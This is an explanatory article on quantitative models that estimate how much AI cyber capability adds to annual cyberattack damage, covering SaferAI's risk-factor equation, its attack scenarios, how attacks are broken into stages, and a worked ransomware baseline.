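# Quantitative risk models linking AI cyber capability to expected harm

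## What a cyber harm model estimates

A cyber harm model estimates how much money a given kind of cyberattack costs its victims in an average year. To estimate the harm AI adds, AI researchers calculate this cost twice, first assuming that attackers get negligible help from AI, then assuming that they use an AI system of some stated ability. They then subtract the first result from the second.

Researchers began building these models because AI companies mostly publish test scores rather than estimates of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reports that the company's Astra model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether an AI can turn known software flaws into working attack code. That score alone isn't enough to determine whether a criminal gang with full use of such a system would do 5% more damage in a year or ten times as much. The damage depends on how many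 gangs would use the system, whether writing attack code was what held them back before, how well their victims defend themselves and how much a break-in costs.

### Capability thresholds and what they leave out

In the meantime, most leading developers work with if-then rules. A company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that would worry it, then tests each new model and adds safeguards if the model reaches that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, outlines much the same approach in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025 and that nine of them used capability thresholds.

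OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. One way for a model to count as Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained it to refuse more requests, and planned to limit its most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

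The if-then procedure worked as designed here, but it is hard to tell from it how much safer anyone is. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is plainly an improvement, but the refusal rates don't show whether it prevents a million dollars of damage a year or a billion, or whether the remaining 8.5% is tolerable. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient without giving a figure for the harm before or after them.

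Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have made this their main objection to capability thresholds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that unless developers measure risk itself, they cannot know how much their safeguards reduce it, or show that the safeguards are enough. It adds that testing one ability at a time misses how abilities combine and leaves out the attackers and their targets. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), argues that companies confuse inputs with outputs when they stop at capability scores, as they tend to do, because those scores are only inputs to a risk model. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written at the Centre for the Governance of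 AI (GovAI), points out that it is difficult to say whether a weak test result means a model is safe, or whether a strong one means it is too risky.

The objection is a little too strong as a description of what companies do. OpenAI states that it evaluates how likely severe harms are in deployment, taking its safeguards into account. Excerpts collected by METR show that Google DeepMind words one of its chemical and biological thresholds in terms of additional expected harm over a world without generative AI. Anthropic has gone further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's revised safety policy, Anthropic now commits to a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses both the overall risk and the risk its models add. Developers do reason about harm, then, but they mostly have not published estimates in units of harm, with the working shown, that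 an outsider could check and dispute.

### The basic equation

The estimate that SaferAI's researchers propose is a product of four quantities, which they call risk factors:

**expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of successful attacks per year. The fourth converts that number into money, so the result is in dollars per year. Engineers use the same quantity for floods and structural failures. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the textbook version, which is the yearly probability of an event times its cost.

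Why four factors and not two? Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from three: how often somebody sets off the chain of events, how likely the whole chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For deliberate misuse they split the first of these into actors and attempts, because AI could change the two for different reasons. It might draw in people who would otherwise not have attacked anyone, and it might let existing attackers work faster. An expert can think about those separately. (The researchers also break the probability of success into the stages of an attack, for the same reason.)

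An example with invented numbers shows how the parts of a model combine. Without AI, 100 gangs each attempt a type of extortion against small firms 10 times a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year. The gangs then get an AI system that improves everything somewhat.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
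|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$10 million** | **$32.4 million** | **× 3.24** |

The column without AI is the baseline. The last column shows uplift, a word researchers use for both the change in a single factor and the change in the total. The difference between the two totals, $22.4 million a year, is the marginal damage, which would not have happened without the AI.

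The total more than triples even though no factor in the table rises by more than half. Someone who looked only at the probability of success, the factor that hacking tests inform most directly, would expect damage to rise from $10 million to $15 million.

The same arithmetic can put a value on a safeguard. If the developer blocks all the help the AI gives with the break-in itself, the probability of success falls back to 2%, while the other three factors stay at their AI-assisted levels. Damage drops to $21.6 million, so the safeguard removes $10.8 million of the $22.4 million the AI added, a bit less than half. A capability threshold can't produce such an estimate. The safeguard's value also depends on the other factors. If the AI had raised only the probability of success, the same safeguard would have saved $5 million. This difference illustrates the complaint about testing abilities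 one at a time.

A problem with a larger uplift multiple can still have less marginal damage in dollars. Tripling the damage from a $10 million problem adds $20 million, while a 10% rise in a $10 billion problem adds $1 billion. Modellers therefore have to work hard on the baseline, even though AI plays almost no part in it.

Multiplying the four averages in the equation gives the right average only if the factors vary independently, and here they probably don't. When an attack gets easier, more people will try it. If the number of actors and the probability of success tend to be high together, the true expected damage is higher than the product of the averages. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they do not model this link.

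### Where the method comes from

The approach comes from general risk analysis, not from work on AI. The usual reference, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), holds that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. A full answer is a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and amount of damage.

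They also separated hazard, a source of danger, from risk, which includes the chance that the danger turns into actual loss. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. An AI's skill at hacking is likewise a hazard, which test scores measure. How much risk it creates depends on what stands between the skill and the victims.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, and their objection applies to the equation above. The product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion and a certain yearly loss of $10 million both have an expected yearly loss of $10 million, but hardly anyone would regard them as equivalent. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows, for each amount of damage, the probability that losses will exceed it.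 They added that a single curve is not enough, because analysts are also unsure where the curve lies.

SaferAI's researchers partly address this by collecting a range for each factor instead of a single value, and by aiming for claims of the form "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". But Murray and colleagues admit that their ranges describe the experts' uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of possible losses. They say the method therefore probably understates risk where a few enormous attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such cases separately.

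Kaplan and Garrick were writing after the first big application of this kind of thinking, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Tom Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes its history in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job included promoting nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. No reactor had yet had the kind of meltdown they were asking about, so they couldn't count past cases. By 1971, though, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller faults that could produce it. An engineer who can estimate how often each pump and valve fails can then work out how often they fail in a combination that causes an accident. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.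 A team led by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission spent three years and $3 million on the study.

The study was badly received because the team had little data and its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities far more confidently than the data allowed. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC accepted the criticism and warned its staff to be careful with the technique. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, in 1979. It involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by the operators, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the chairman of the NRC was describing it as important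 to licensing and inspection.

The episode is a fair guide to what to expect from cyber harm models at this stage. The reactor study was useful for finding weak points well before anyone had reason to trust its overall risk estimate. In one respect, the comparison makes cyber models look better than they are. Attackers pick their targets and change their methods when something stops working, so a failure rate taken from last year's attacks goes out of date much faster than one for reactor valves.

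### The AI models and their intended users

In its first attempt, a March 2025 pilot, SaferAI asked security experts about a single factor in a single attack (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). In December 2025 SaferAI published its full methodology and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur efforts to state operations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, takes a related approach using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities. GovAI's 2026 model covers one threat in depth, self-spreading worms that destroy data.

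Who is supposed to use the results? Murray and colleagues, in the report on the nine models, have four groups in mind:

- Security teams and vendors could see where AI helps attackers most and put their effort there.
- People who design AI tests could find out which estimates are shakiest and write tests that would firm them up.
- Developers could judge whether a model is safe enough to release with its abilities considered together.
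- Regulators could set limits in units of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something like this when it requires that catastrophic aircraft failures happen less than once per billion flight hours.

The same report recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions yet. The researchers still published them because figures make disagreement visible. Two experts can both call a risk "significant" without noticing that one of them means ten times as much as the other. Figures can also turn out wrong in a way that words can't. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual losses barely move, its makers have to find the mistake.

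Some of the four groups can tolerate errors in the numbers better than others. Suppose the damage per success in the toy example was ten times too low in both columns. Correcting it would raise the totals to $100 million and $324 million, but the uplift would still be 3.24, and the same factors would still contribute the most to it. A security team could therefore still use the faulty model to find where AI helps most within one kind of attack. A regulator trying to cap damage at $50 million a year would get the wrong answer, because the total with AI is under the cap in the faulty version and far over it in the corrected one.

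Halstead and Righetti note that a model can show how risky a capability is, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulator would face that decision even with a perfect estimate.

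## Choosing attack scenarios and breaking them into stages

The four risk factors have definite values only for a specific attack. An amateur who emails fake invoices and a spy agency that breaks into a missile manufacturer face very different odds, and an average of the two would be useless. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises AI companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. SaferAI's researchers needed enough detail for experts to quantify every part, so they could model only a few scenarios.

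### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray and colleagues define an attack by its actor, its target and its method, which they call the vector. They also considered the attacker's intent and the target's defences, but these mostly follow from the other three. For example, someone who encrypts a company's files and demands payment is after money.

SaferAI classified actors using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which ranks hacking operations from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of leading states). SaferAI defines an OC3 actor as one that performs operations up to OC3. For targets, it sorted the critical sectors on US and British government lists into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, espionage targets, infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services. For methods, it started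 from Google DeepMind's framework for analysing AI-assisted attack chains. Some of the framework's categories, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack, so SaferAI worked with security experts to describe whole attacks instead.

Lists like these allow 560 combinations, according to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common and threw out unrealistic pairings, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and they removed near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list over several rounds, leaving nine scenarios.

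| | Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 phishing | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Deceptive emails, then a doctored invoice that redirects a payment |
| 2 | OC2 data breach | One to three people with about $10,000 | Smaller organisations with private data, such as clinics and law firms | Entry with bought passwords, data theft, threat to publish |
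| 3 | OC2 initial access broker | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing that installs password-stealing software; the broker sells the passwords |
| 4 | OC3 denial of service | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | OC3 ransomware, small firm | About ten people with about $1 million | Firms with revenue of $10–50 million | Entry through flawed internet-facing software, then data theft and encryption |
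| 6 | OC3 ransomware, large firm | As in 5 | Firms with revenue of $250 million–$1 billion | As in 5 |
| 7 | OC4 small infrastructure | A leading cyber-capable institution | A regional electricity utility with about 500,000 customers | Moving from office computers to control systems to cause an outage |
| 8 | OC4 large infrastructure | As in 7 | A multi-state utility with 7–9 million customers | As in 7 |
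| 9 | OC5 espionage | The top cyber unit of a leading state | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Malware that keeps rewriting itself, used to steal designs |

Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same kind of attacker and the same method, and so do 7 and 8. Within each pair, only the size of the target differs, along with the stronger defences that larger organisations tend to have. The researchers wanted to see whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims, an effect they call target uplift. They had no formula for it, so they compared how the numbers of attackers and successful attacks changed within each pair. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of target uplift, and the infrastructure pair showed mixed signs. The comparison is also rather indirect, because if more gangs attack large firms, it can't show how many moved up from small firms and how many are new to crime.

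Six of the nine scenarios have targets in the money-or-data group, and none covers transport or emergency services. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, the researchers say they believe the nine represent the most risk. That may well be right, but nobody has estimated the damage from the scenarios they left out. They also picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the average uplift across the nine doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers in general.

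### Stages instead of attack trees

SaferAI breaks down the probability of success further than the other three factors, because that factor is the most complex and the most informative about where AI helps. A common tool for this is the attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it.

Murray and colleagues considered building a tree for one typical network per scenario but decided against it for three reasons. AI might help a lot against that network and very little against another firm's, so a single network represents thousands of victims poorly. Little data exists on how often attackers get past one specific setup. Finally, a full tree has so many branches, many of which depend on each other, that experts might never answer all the questions.

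SaferAI takes its attack stages from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour from the American non-profit MITRE. The stages are ATT&CK's 14 tactics, which are things an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network (initial access) or spreading from one computer to others (lateral movement). Under each tactic, ATT&CK lists techniques, the specific ways of achieving it. The researchers preferred ATT&CK to another common scheme, Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, because ATT&CK's larger set of categories suits both an amateur's short attack and a state's long one.

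Modellers have to judge how finely to split an attack. Experts find narrow questions easier, and modellers can match a narrow question to a test of one AI skill. But a broad question, such as how often state agencies get into networks, lets an expert draw on a general sense of how often they succeed by any method. An estimate for one particular method leaves out all the others.

Fabien, a commenter on the LessWrong summary, guessed that security experts would do better if researchers described the AI system to them and asked directly for the total annual damage, instead of asking about each stage. Experts who think about the total can allow for things that a chain of stages omits, such as defenders who spend more as their losses mount. One of the researchers replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to answer and easier to agree on. Fabien thought easier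 agreement was a bad reason to use them, because experts who agree on every stage but disagree about the total must disagree with how the organisers combine the stages, and asking only about the stages hides that disagreement.

The researcher answered that experts who give different totals may have different attacks in mind, and that narrow questions make them consider the same one. They also cited a textbook that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved the estimates, but conceded that the findings might not apply to cyber risk. SaferAI would like to ask experts for both a total and estimates by stage, then compare the answers, but has lacked the time and the money to pay them. For now, the better argument for stages is that they show where in an attack AI helps, which a single total can't show.

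### Which stages count

For each scenario, the researchers go through the 14 tactics and ask whether failing at each one would ruin the whole attack. In the small-firm ransomware model, they drop persistence (keeping long-term access to a machine) because a gang that works quickly can do without it. They drop credential access (stealing passwords) partly because it overlaps with the stage in which the gang gains administrator rights. They also drop defence evasion. Attackers must avoid detection throughout, so the risk of being caught already lowers the odds of success at the other stages, and a separate stage would count that risk twice.

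That model sets the success probability at 100% for two stages, reconnaissance (finding victims) and resource development (getting hold of tools). A gang that fails at either never launches the attack, so the number of attempts per year should account for those failures. Another reason applies in the access broker scenario, where the broker prepares one phishing campaign for hundreds or thousands of recipients, but the later stages succeed or fail separately at each target.

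A stage set at 100% leaves no room for AI to raise its probability, although AI could plausibly help a lot with choosing victims or writing convincing emails. Murray and colleagues answer that better preparation should raise the probabilities of the later stages. This can work, but only if the experts remember to include the benefit when they estimate those stages.

That leaves nine stages at which the ransomware gang can fail, and their baseline estimates multiply to a 6.4% chance of success.

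The researchers split a stage further, into techniques, only when AI would help with some techniques more than others and they know enough about how the attackers work. They often know too little about OC4 and OC5 attackers to do this. They also don't split stages that nearly always succeed. In the ransomware model, they split only the last stage, impact, because a chatbot might help a gang with its extortion demands even if it helps little with the encryption. They count the victim's decision to pay under damage, not under the probability of success.

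Three rules cover the ways in which techniques can combine. Suppose that one technique works 50% of the time and another 40%.

- AND: the attacker needs both. The stage succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time.
- OR: either is enough, and the attacker can try both. The stage succeeds 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 70% of the time.
- CHOICE: either is enough, but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a second attempt would risk exposure. If half of all attackers pick each technique, the stage succeeds 45% of the time.

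The OR rule assumes that the two techniques succeed or fail independently, but a company that guards well against one is probably careful about the other too. In the extreme case, where the second technique works only at companies where the first would also work, an attacker who tries both has a 50% chance of success, not 70%.

Modellers often add a "leak" term to such rules to account for unlisted routes. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity, and the researchers say they don't claim to have covered every route. Omitting routes lowers the estimates, and the error could be larger for the AI-assisted case than for the baseline, since a capable AI might find routes that human attackers rarely use.

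### Multiplying the stages

An attack succeeds only if all of its stages do. If s₁ stands for success at the first stage, s₂ for success at the second and so on, the probability is

**P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)**

where the vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact however the stages depend on each other, provided that each estimate takes all the earlier successes into account.

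In an invented example, attackers succeed at each stage 90% of the time against the careless half of firms and 10% of the time against the careful half. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, so an expert who estimates each stage without considering the earlier ones would put a three-stage attack's chance of success at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The true figure is 36.5%, because attackers who get through the first stage are mostly inside careless firms, which raises their success rate to 82% at the second stage and 89% at the third.

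SaferAI asks its experts to condition each stage only on the one before, so they don't have to keep eight conditions in mind when they reach the ninth stage. Murray and colleagues justify this shortcut by noting that the attack fails if any stage fails, but that reason isn't quite sufficient. The shortcut is exact if success at one stage implies success at all earlier stages, as it would if attackers had to finish each stage before starting the next.

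In the example, an expert who takes "stage two succeeded" to mean that the attacker has completed both earlier stages gives the correct 89% for the third stage. An expert who assumes nothing about stage one gives 82%, which lowers the product of the stage probabilities from 36.5% to about 34%. With nine such stages the gap is much wider, 19% against 10%. Most experts probably do picture an attacker who has completed the earlier stages, but attackers don't always follow ATT&CK's order, so it isn't always obvious which stages those are.

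Some of the connection between stages comes from the AI, since a system good enough to help with one stage will probably help with others. Experts can allow for this because SaferAI asks them to estimate each stage's chance of success given an AI of a stated ability. SaferAI doesn't ask again about stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

### Attacks that don't fit the chain

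The model makes a strong simplification by treating each stage as either a success or a failure. In the ransomware scenarios, the gang has to both steal the victim's data and encrypt the files. If it only steals the data, the attack counts as a failure and adds nothing to the expected damage, even though the gang can still threaten to publish what it stole. Some gangs now prefer to work this way. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, which is known for doing both but increasingly only steals data. They call the all-or-nothing rule a first approximation that keeps the number of estimates manageable, and they want later models to include partial success.

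Attackers may also have to repeat a stage, such as moving from one computer to another, and SaferAI asks for one probability that covers all of the moves. If a gang's first move works 80% of the time and each of two further moves works 95% of the time, because the gang can reuse its method, the combined probability is 72%. An expert who overlooked the reuse would give all three moves an 80% chance and get 51%. The experts have to work this out in their heads, along with how many moves a typical attack needs.

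Experts may also have to average over quite different routes within a single stage. When SaferAI's experts discussed lateral movement, some noted that an attacker could either exploit a software flaw or trick an employee, and that even a fairly weak AI could help with the second. The group's estimates for that stage varied widely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only one path per attack and at most 14 stages simplified the model but made the experts' questions harder to answer. They suggest splitting the hardest questions into smaller ones in future.

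Criminal supply chains are harder to model because no single group carries out the whole attack. An initial access broker's work ends when the stolen passwords go on sale. At that point, the victim has only had to pay to clean up its computers. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords. SaferAI modelled the broker in detail but the buyer only roughly, with assumptions about how often stolen passwords lead to a successful ransomware attack and how much such an attack costs. It left out other uses of the passwords.

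The researchers suggest that the broker model could in future feed into a ransomware model. The existing small-firm ransomware model would need changes first, because its gang gets in through a software flaw rather than with bought passwords.

Attacks with no precedent are the hardest case. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such hackers attempt this today, the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are both zero. Experts then can't estimate AI's effect as a multiple of the baseline, so they have to estimate absolute numbers with no past cases to start from. The researchers say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack, which nobody has thought of yet, would need a different approach.

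SaferAI's large-infrastructure scenario is partly of this kind. The past incidents the researchers list for it are precedents for parts of the attack, but not for the whole. Even so, the scenario is fairly modest, with about one million utility customers losing power. In a July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe considers a catastrophic attack on the US grid that would black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record.

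The methodology paper acknowledges that the selection is biased towards familiar attacks. It defends this on the grounds that the models covered only 12 months, and that new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk in that time. This was reasonable in December 2025, but it applies only to 2026, and it addresses how likely such attacks are more than how bad they could be. Experts had suggested new threats to SaferAI, including AI-driven worms. Halstead and Righetti have since modelled worms separately, by asking what would happen if AI removed a single bottleneck.

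### Why the nine don't add up to global cyber risk

A company deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know its total effect on cybercrime. The nine results can't be added up to estimate this, mainly because the scenarios are so narrow. For example, the small-firm ransomware model covers groups of about ten people who attack firms of a certain size, get in through a software flaw, and both steal and encrypt data. About 10 of an estimated 700 ransomware affiliates (groups or individuals who carry out attacks with a larger gang's software) were left after the researchers applied all of these conditions.

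Murray and colleagues say they first aimed for broad coverage but narrowed the scenarios as they went, because experts couldn't give credible estimates for vaguer ones. Covering much more of cybercrime at the same level of detail would require many more models.

The gaps matter even where each missing attack is small. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that harm from cybercrime accumulates over many separate incidents, while companies' safety frameworks mostly focus on single large events. A list of nine carefully chosen attacks could miss much of this cumulative harm.

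Adding more models would create a double-counting problem. If SaferAI added a scenario for gangs that buy passwords from brokers and then use ransomware, the damage from those attacks would appear both there and in the broker model. Criminals also switch between types of attack. If AI makes ransomware more profitable and some fraudsters take it up, harm from ransomware rises while harm from fraud falls, but two separate models would not account for the fall unless they were linked.

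Even if the nine scenarios were known to account for a tenth of today's losses, multiplying their added damage by ten would probably overestimate the total damage AI adds. It would assume that AI helps just as much with all other attacks, but SaferAI chose these nine partly because it expected AI to help with them.

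## Estimating annual damage without AI

Murray and colleagues published one of their nine baselines in full, with their reasons for each number. It covers the small-firm ransomware scenario, in which gangs of about ten people attack firms with revenue of $10–50 million. They took their data mainly from security companies, but also from police and government agencies and the security press, and an expert reviewed the result. They estimate that these attacks cost victims about $102 million a year.

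### Counting the gangs

Nobody has a list of ransomware gangs, so Murray and colleagues start from a rough total of affiliates, who pay a large operator a share of their ransoms to use its software, and narrow it down. LockBit, a leading operator until police disrupted it in February 2024, had about 190 affiliates. The researchers assume that the three biggest operators have 150 each and another five have 50 each, for a total of 700.

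| Who remains | Share kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | | 700 |
| Gangs of about ten people (OC3) | about a third | 200 |
| …that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| …that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| …that get in through a software flaw | 29% | 10 |

The researchers round their intermediate figures freely (a third of 700 is 233). Some of the shares also have much better support than others. The first is an assumption, while the second comes from data in which 39% of attacked companies fell into this revenue band.

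The third share could easily have been very different. The researchers found three security companies that put data theft at 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases. But *The State of Ransomware 2025* (2025), the security company Sophos' survey of 3,400 organisations hit by ransomware, found that only 22% of victims with 100–500 employees whose data was encrypted also had data stolen. A share of 96% would give a final count of 22 gangs, and 22% would give five. The researchers chose 40% because it was the figure they could use most directly.

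Most of these percentages describe attacks or victims, not gangs. This changes the total damage estimate little, because if all 80 gangs used this method in about one attack out of nine, they would do roughly as much damage as ten gangs that used only this method. But those ten would not be actual gangs, which makes it awkward for an expert to estimate how many more would join in with AI's help.

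The researchers get a range of 1 to 40 gangs by making the shares smaller or larger, but they use the same starting figure of 700 for both ends. They think there are about 80 operators but counted affiliates for only eight. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the starting figure would roughly double.

### Attempts per gang

In this model, an attempt begins when a gang tries to exploit a flaw in a particular firm's system. Scanning the internet for vulnerable systems doesn't count. Published figures rarely separate the two. One source's count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 probably includes every scan or phishing email, since it works out to about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people the researchers think work as affiliates.

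Murray and colleagues therefore estimated the number of attempts in three other ways:

- **Working time: 150 a year.** Half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days. That averages 4.25 days, which they round up to five. Six of the ten members work on attacks, so the gang has time for six attempts a week. The researchers thought so small a group would struggle to manage six and halved the number.
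- **Past successes: 350 a year.** Criminals seem to manage three or four successful attacks per person per year. If 10% of attempts succeed, each person makes about 35, and a gang of ten makes 350.
- **Income: 400 a year.** A gang needs about one ransom a month to keep its members motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, 12 ransoms take 400 attempts.

They chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because they trusted the working-time figure most.

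The two higher figures assume a 10% success rate, but the model's estimate is 6.4%. With 6.4%, the figures are about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

The figure of 350 may also be too high. LockBit's affiliates attacked about 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per affiliate per year. The researchers treat an affiliate as one person here, but as a whole gang when they count gangs. If an affiliate is a whole gang, each gang makes only about 35 attempts a year. Two LockBit affiliates prosecuted by US authorities had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which fits the one-person reading, but they may not be typical.

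### The odds of success

The gang must get through nine stages and can fail at any of them. The last column shows the running product of the most likely values.

| Stage | Most likely | Range | Attempts still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting in) | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Execution (running malicious software) | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
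| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | 70–95% | 17.9% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other computers) | 65% | 50–80% | 11.6% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 90% | 75–95% | 10.4% |
| Command and control (staying in contact with the malware) | 90% | 80–100% | 9.4% |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 85% | 70–90% | 8.0% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 60–90% | **6.4%** |

Almost four in five attempts fail in the first three stages. The researchers also know least about these stages, as the wide ranges show.

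The nine numbers are estimates, not measured success rates. The researchers mostly looked up how common a defence is and judged how often attackers would get past it. For example, they put privilege escalation at 70% partly because only 34% of medium-sized firms use multi-factor authentication, compared with 87% of large ones. They put collection at 90% partly because only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data. For initial access, they found a detailed analysis of software flaws but no figures for how often attempts to exploit them work.

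These are sensible guesses, but small errors compound over nine stages. If every stage were ten percentage points less likely to succeed, the result would be 1.7%, about a quarter of the original.

### Damage per successful attack

A victim has to recover from the attack and may also pay a ransom. For recovery, the researchers use the Sophos survey, in which organisations with 100–250 employees reported an average cost of $638,536, including downtime, staff time and lost business. They round this to $650,000.

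Sophos reports a median ransom payment of $106,310 for firms with revenue of $10–50 million. But total damage is the number of attacks times the *mean* cost, and a few very large payments pull the mean far above the median. In the previous year's Sophos survey, the mean ransom demand on firms of this size was $1.7 million and the median was $330,000, a ratio of about five. Murray and colleagues assume the same ratio for payments a year later, which gives a mean of $550,000. They also assume that 30% of victims pay, so the expected ransom is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000.

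Adding the two gives $815,000 per successful attack, about four-fifths of it for recovery.

### The total and its sanity checks

Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year make 2,000 in all. At a 6.4% success rate, 128 succeed, and at about $0.8 million each they cost $102 million a year. This estimate multiplies the most likely values and ignores their ranges, some of which extend much further above the most likely value than below it.

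As one of two checks on the result, the researchers worked out what the criminals would earn. Each gang would take in about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member. After the operator's cut of about 20% and other costs, each member would keep perhaps $150,000. This is well above the $30,000 the researchers assume a Russian security professional earns, but modest compared with the $1.9 million that one LockBit affiliate extorted in three years. They found these earnings plausible.

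The second check compared the ransoms with the worldwide total. The ten gangs have 100 members, who collect about $20 million between them. If all 3,000 affiliates collected as much per person, ransoms worldwide would come to $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the actual figure for 2024 at $813 million.

This agreement is weak evidence because the number of gangs cancels out. If there were 40 gangs, they would have 400 members and collect $80 million, and scaling up to 3,000 people would still give $600 million. The second check therefore repeats the first, with the income per person multiplied by 3,000. Both checks also cover only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage, and don't test the estimate of recovery costs.

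The researchers' notes also contain figures for a check they don't make. Gangs claimed around 600 to 800 victims a month in early 2025, or about 12 a year for each of the 700 affiliates, which is close to the model's 12.8 successes per gang. But the researchers' figures for individual operators mostly come to between three and six victims per affiliate per year. One likely explanation is that there are many more than 700 affiliates and each succeeds less often than the model assumes. These two errors would largely cancel out in the $102 million estimate, but they would still matter later, when experts separately estimate AI's effect on the number of gangs and on their attempts.

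### How far one input moves the total

The table below shows the total when one input at a time is set to the low or high end of the researchers' range. It uses the unrounded $815,000 per success, so it starts from $104 million instead of $102 million.

| Input | Range | Total at low end | Total at high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1–40 | $10 million | $417 million |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75–500 | $39 million | $261 million |
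| Success at execution | 20–90% | $42 million | $188 million |
| Recovery cost | $0.3–1.5 million | $60 million | $213 million |
| Expected ransom | $50,000–400,000 | $90 million | $134 million |

The number of gangs alone can change the total by a factor of 40. If the number of attempts also varies, the total could be anywhere from $4 million to just over $1 billion, although the two numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

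The researchers had the most published figures for the expected ransom, but it matters least to the estimate. Better data on ransom payments would help, but a reasonably accurate count of gangs would improve the estimate much more.

### The quality of the data

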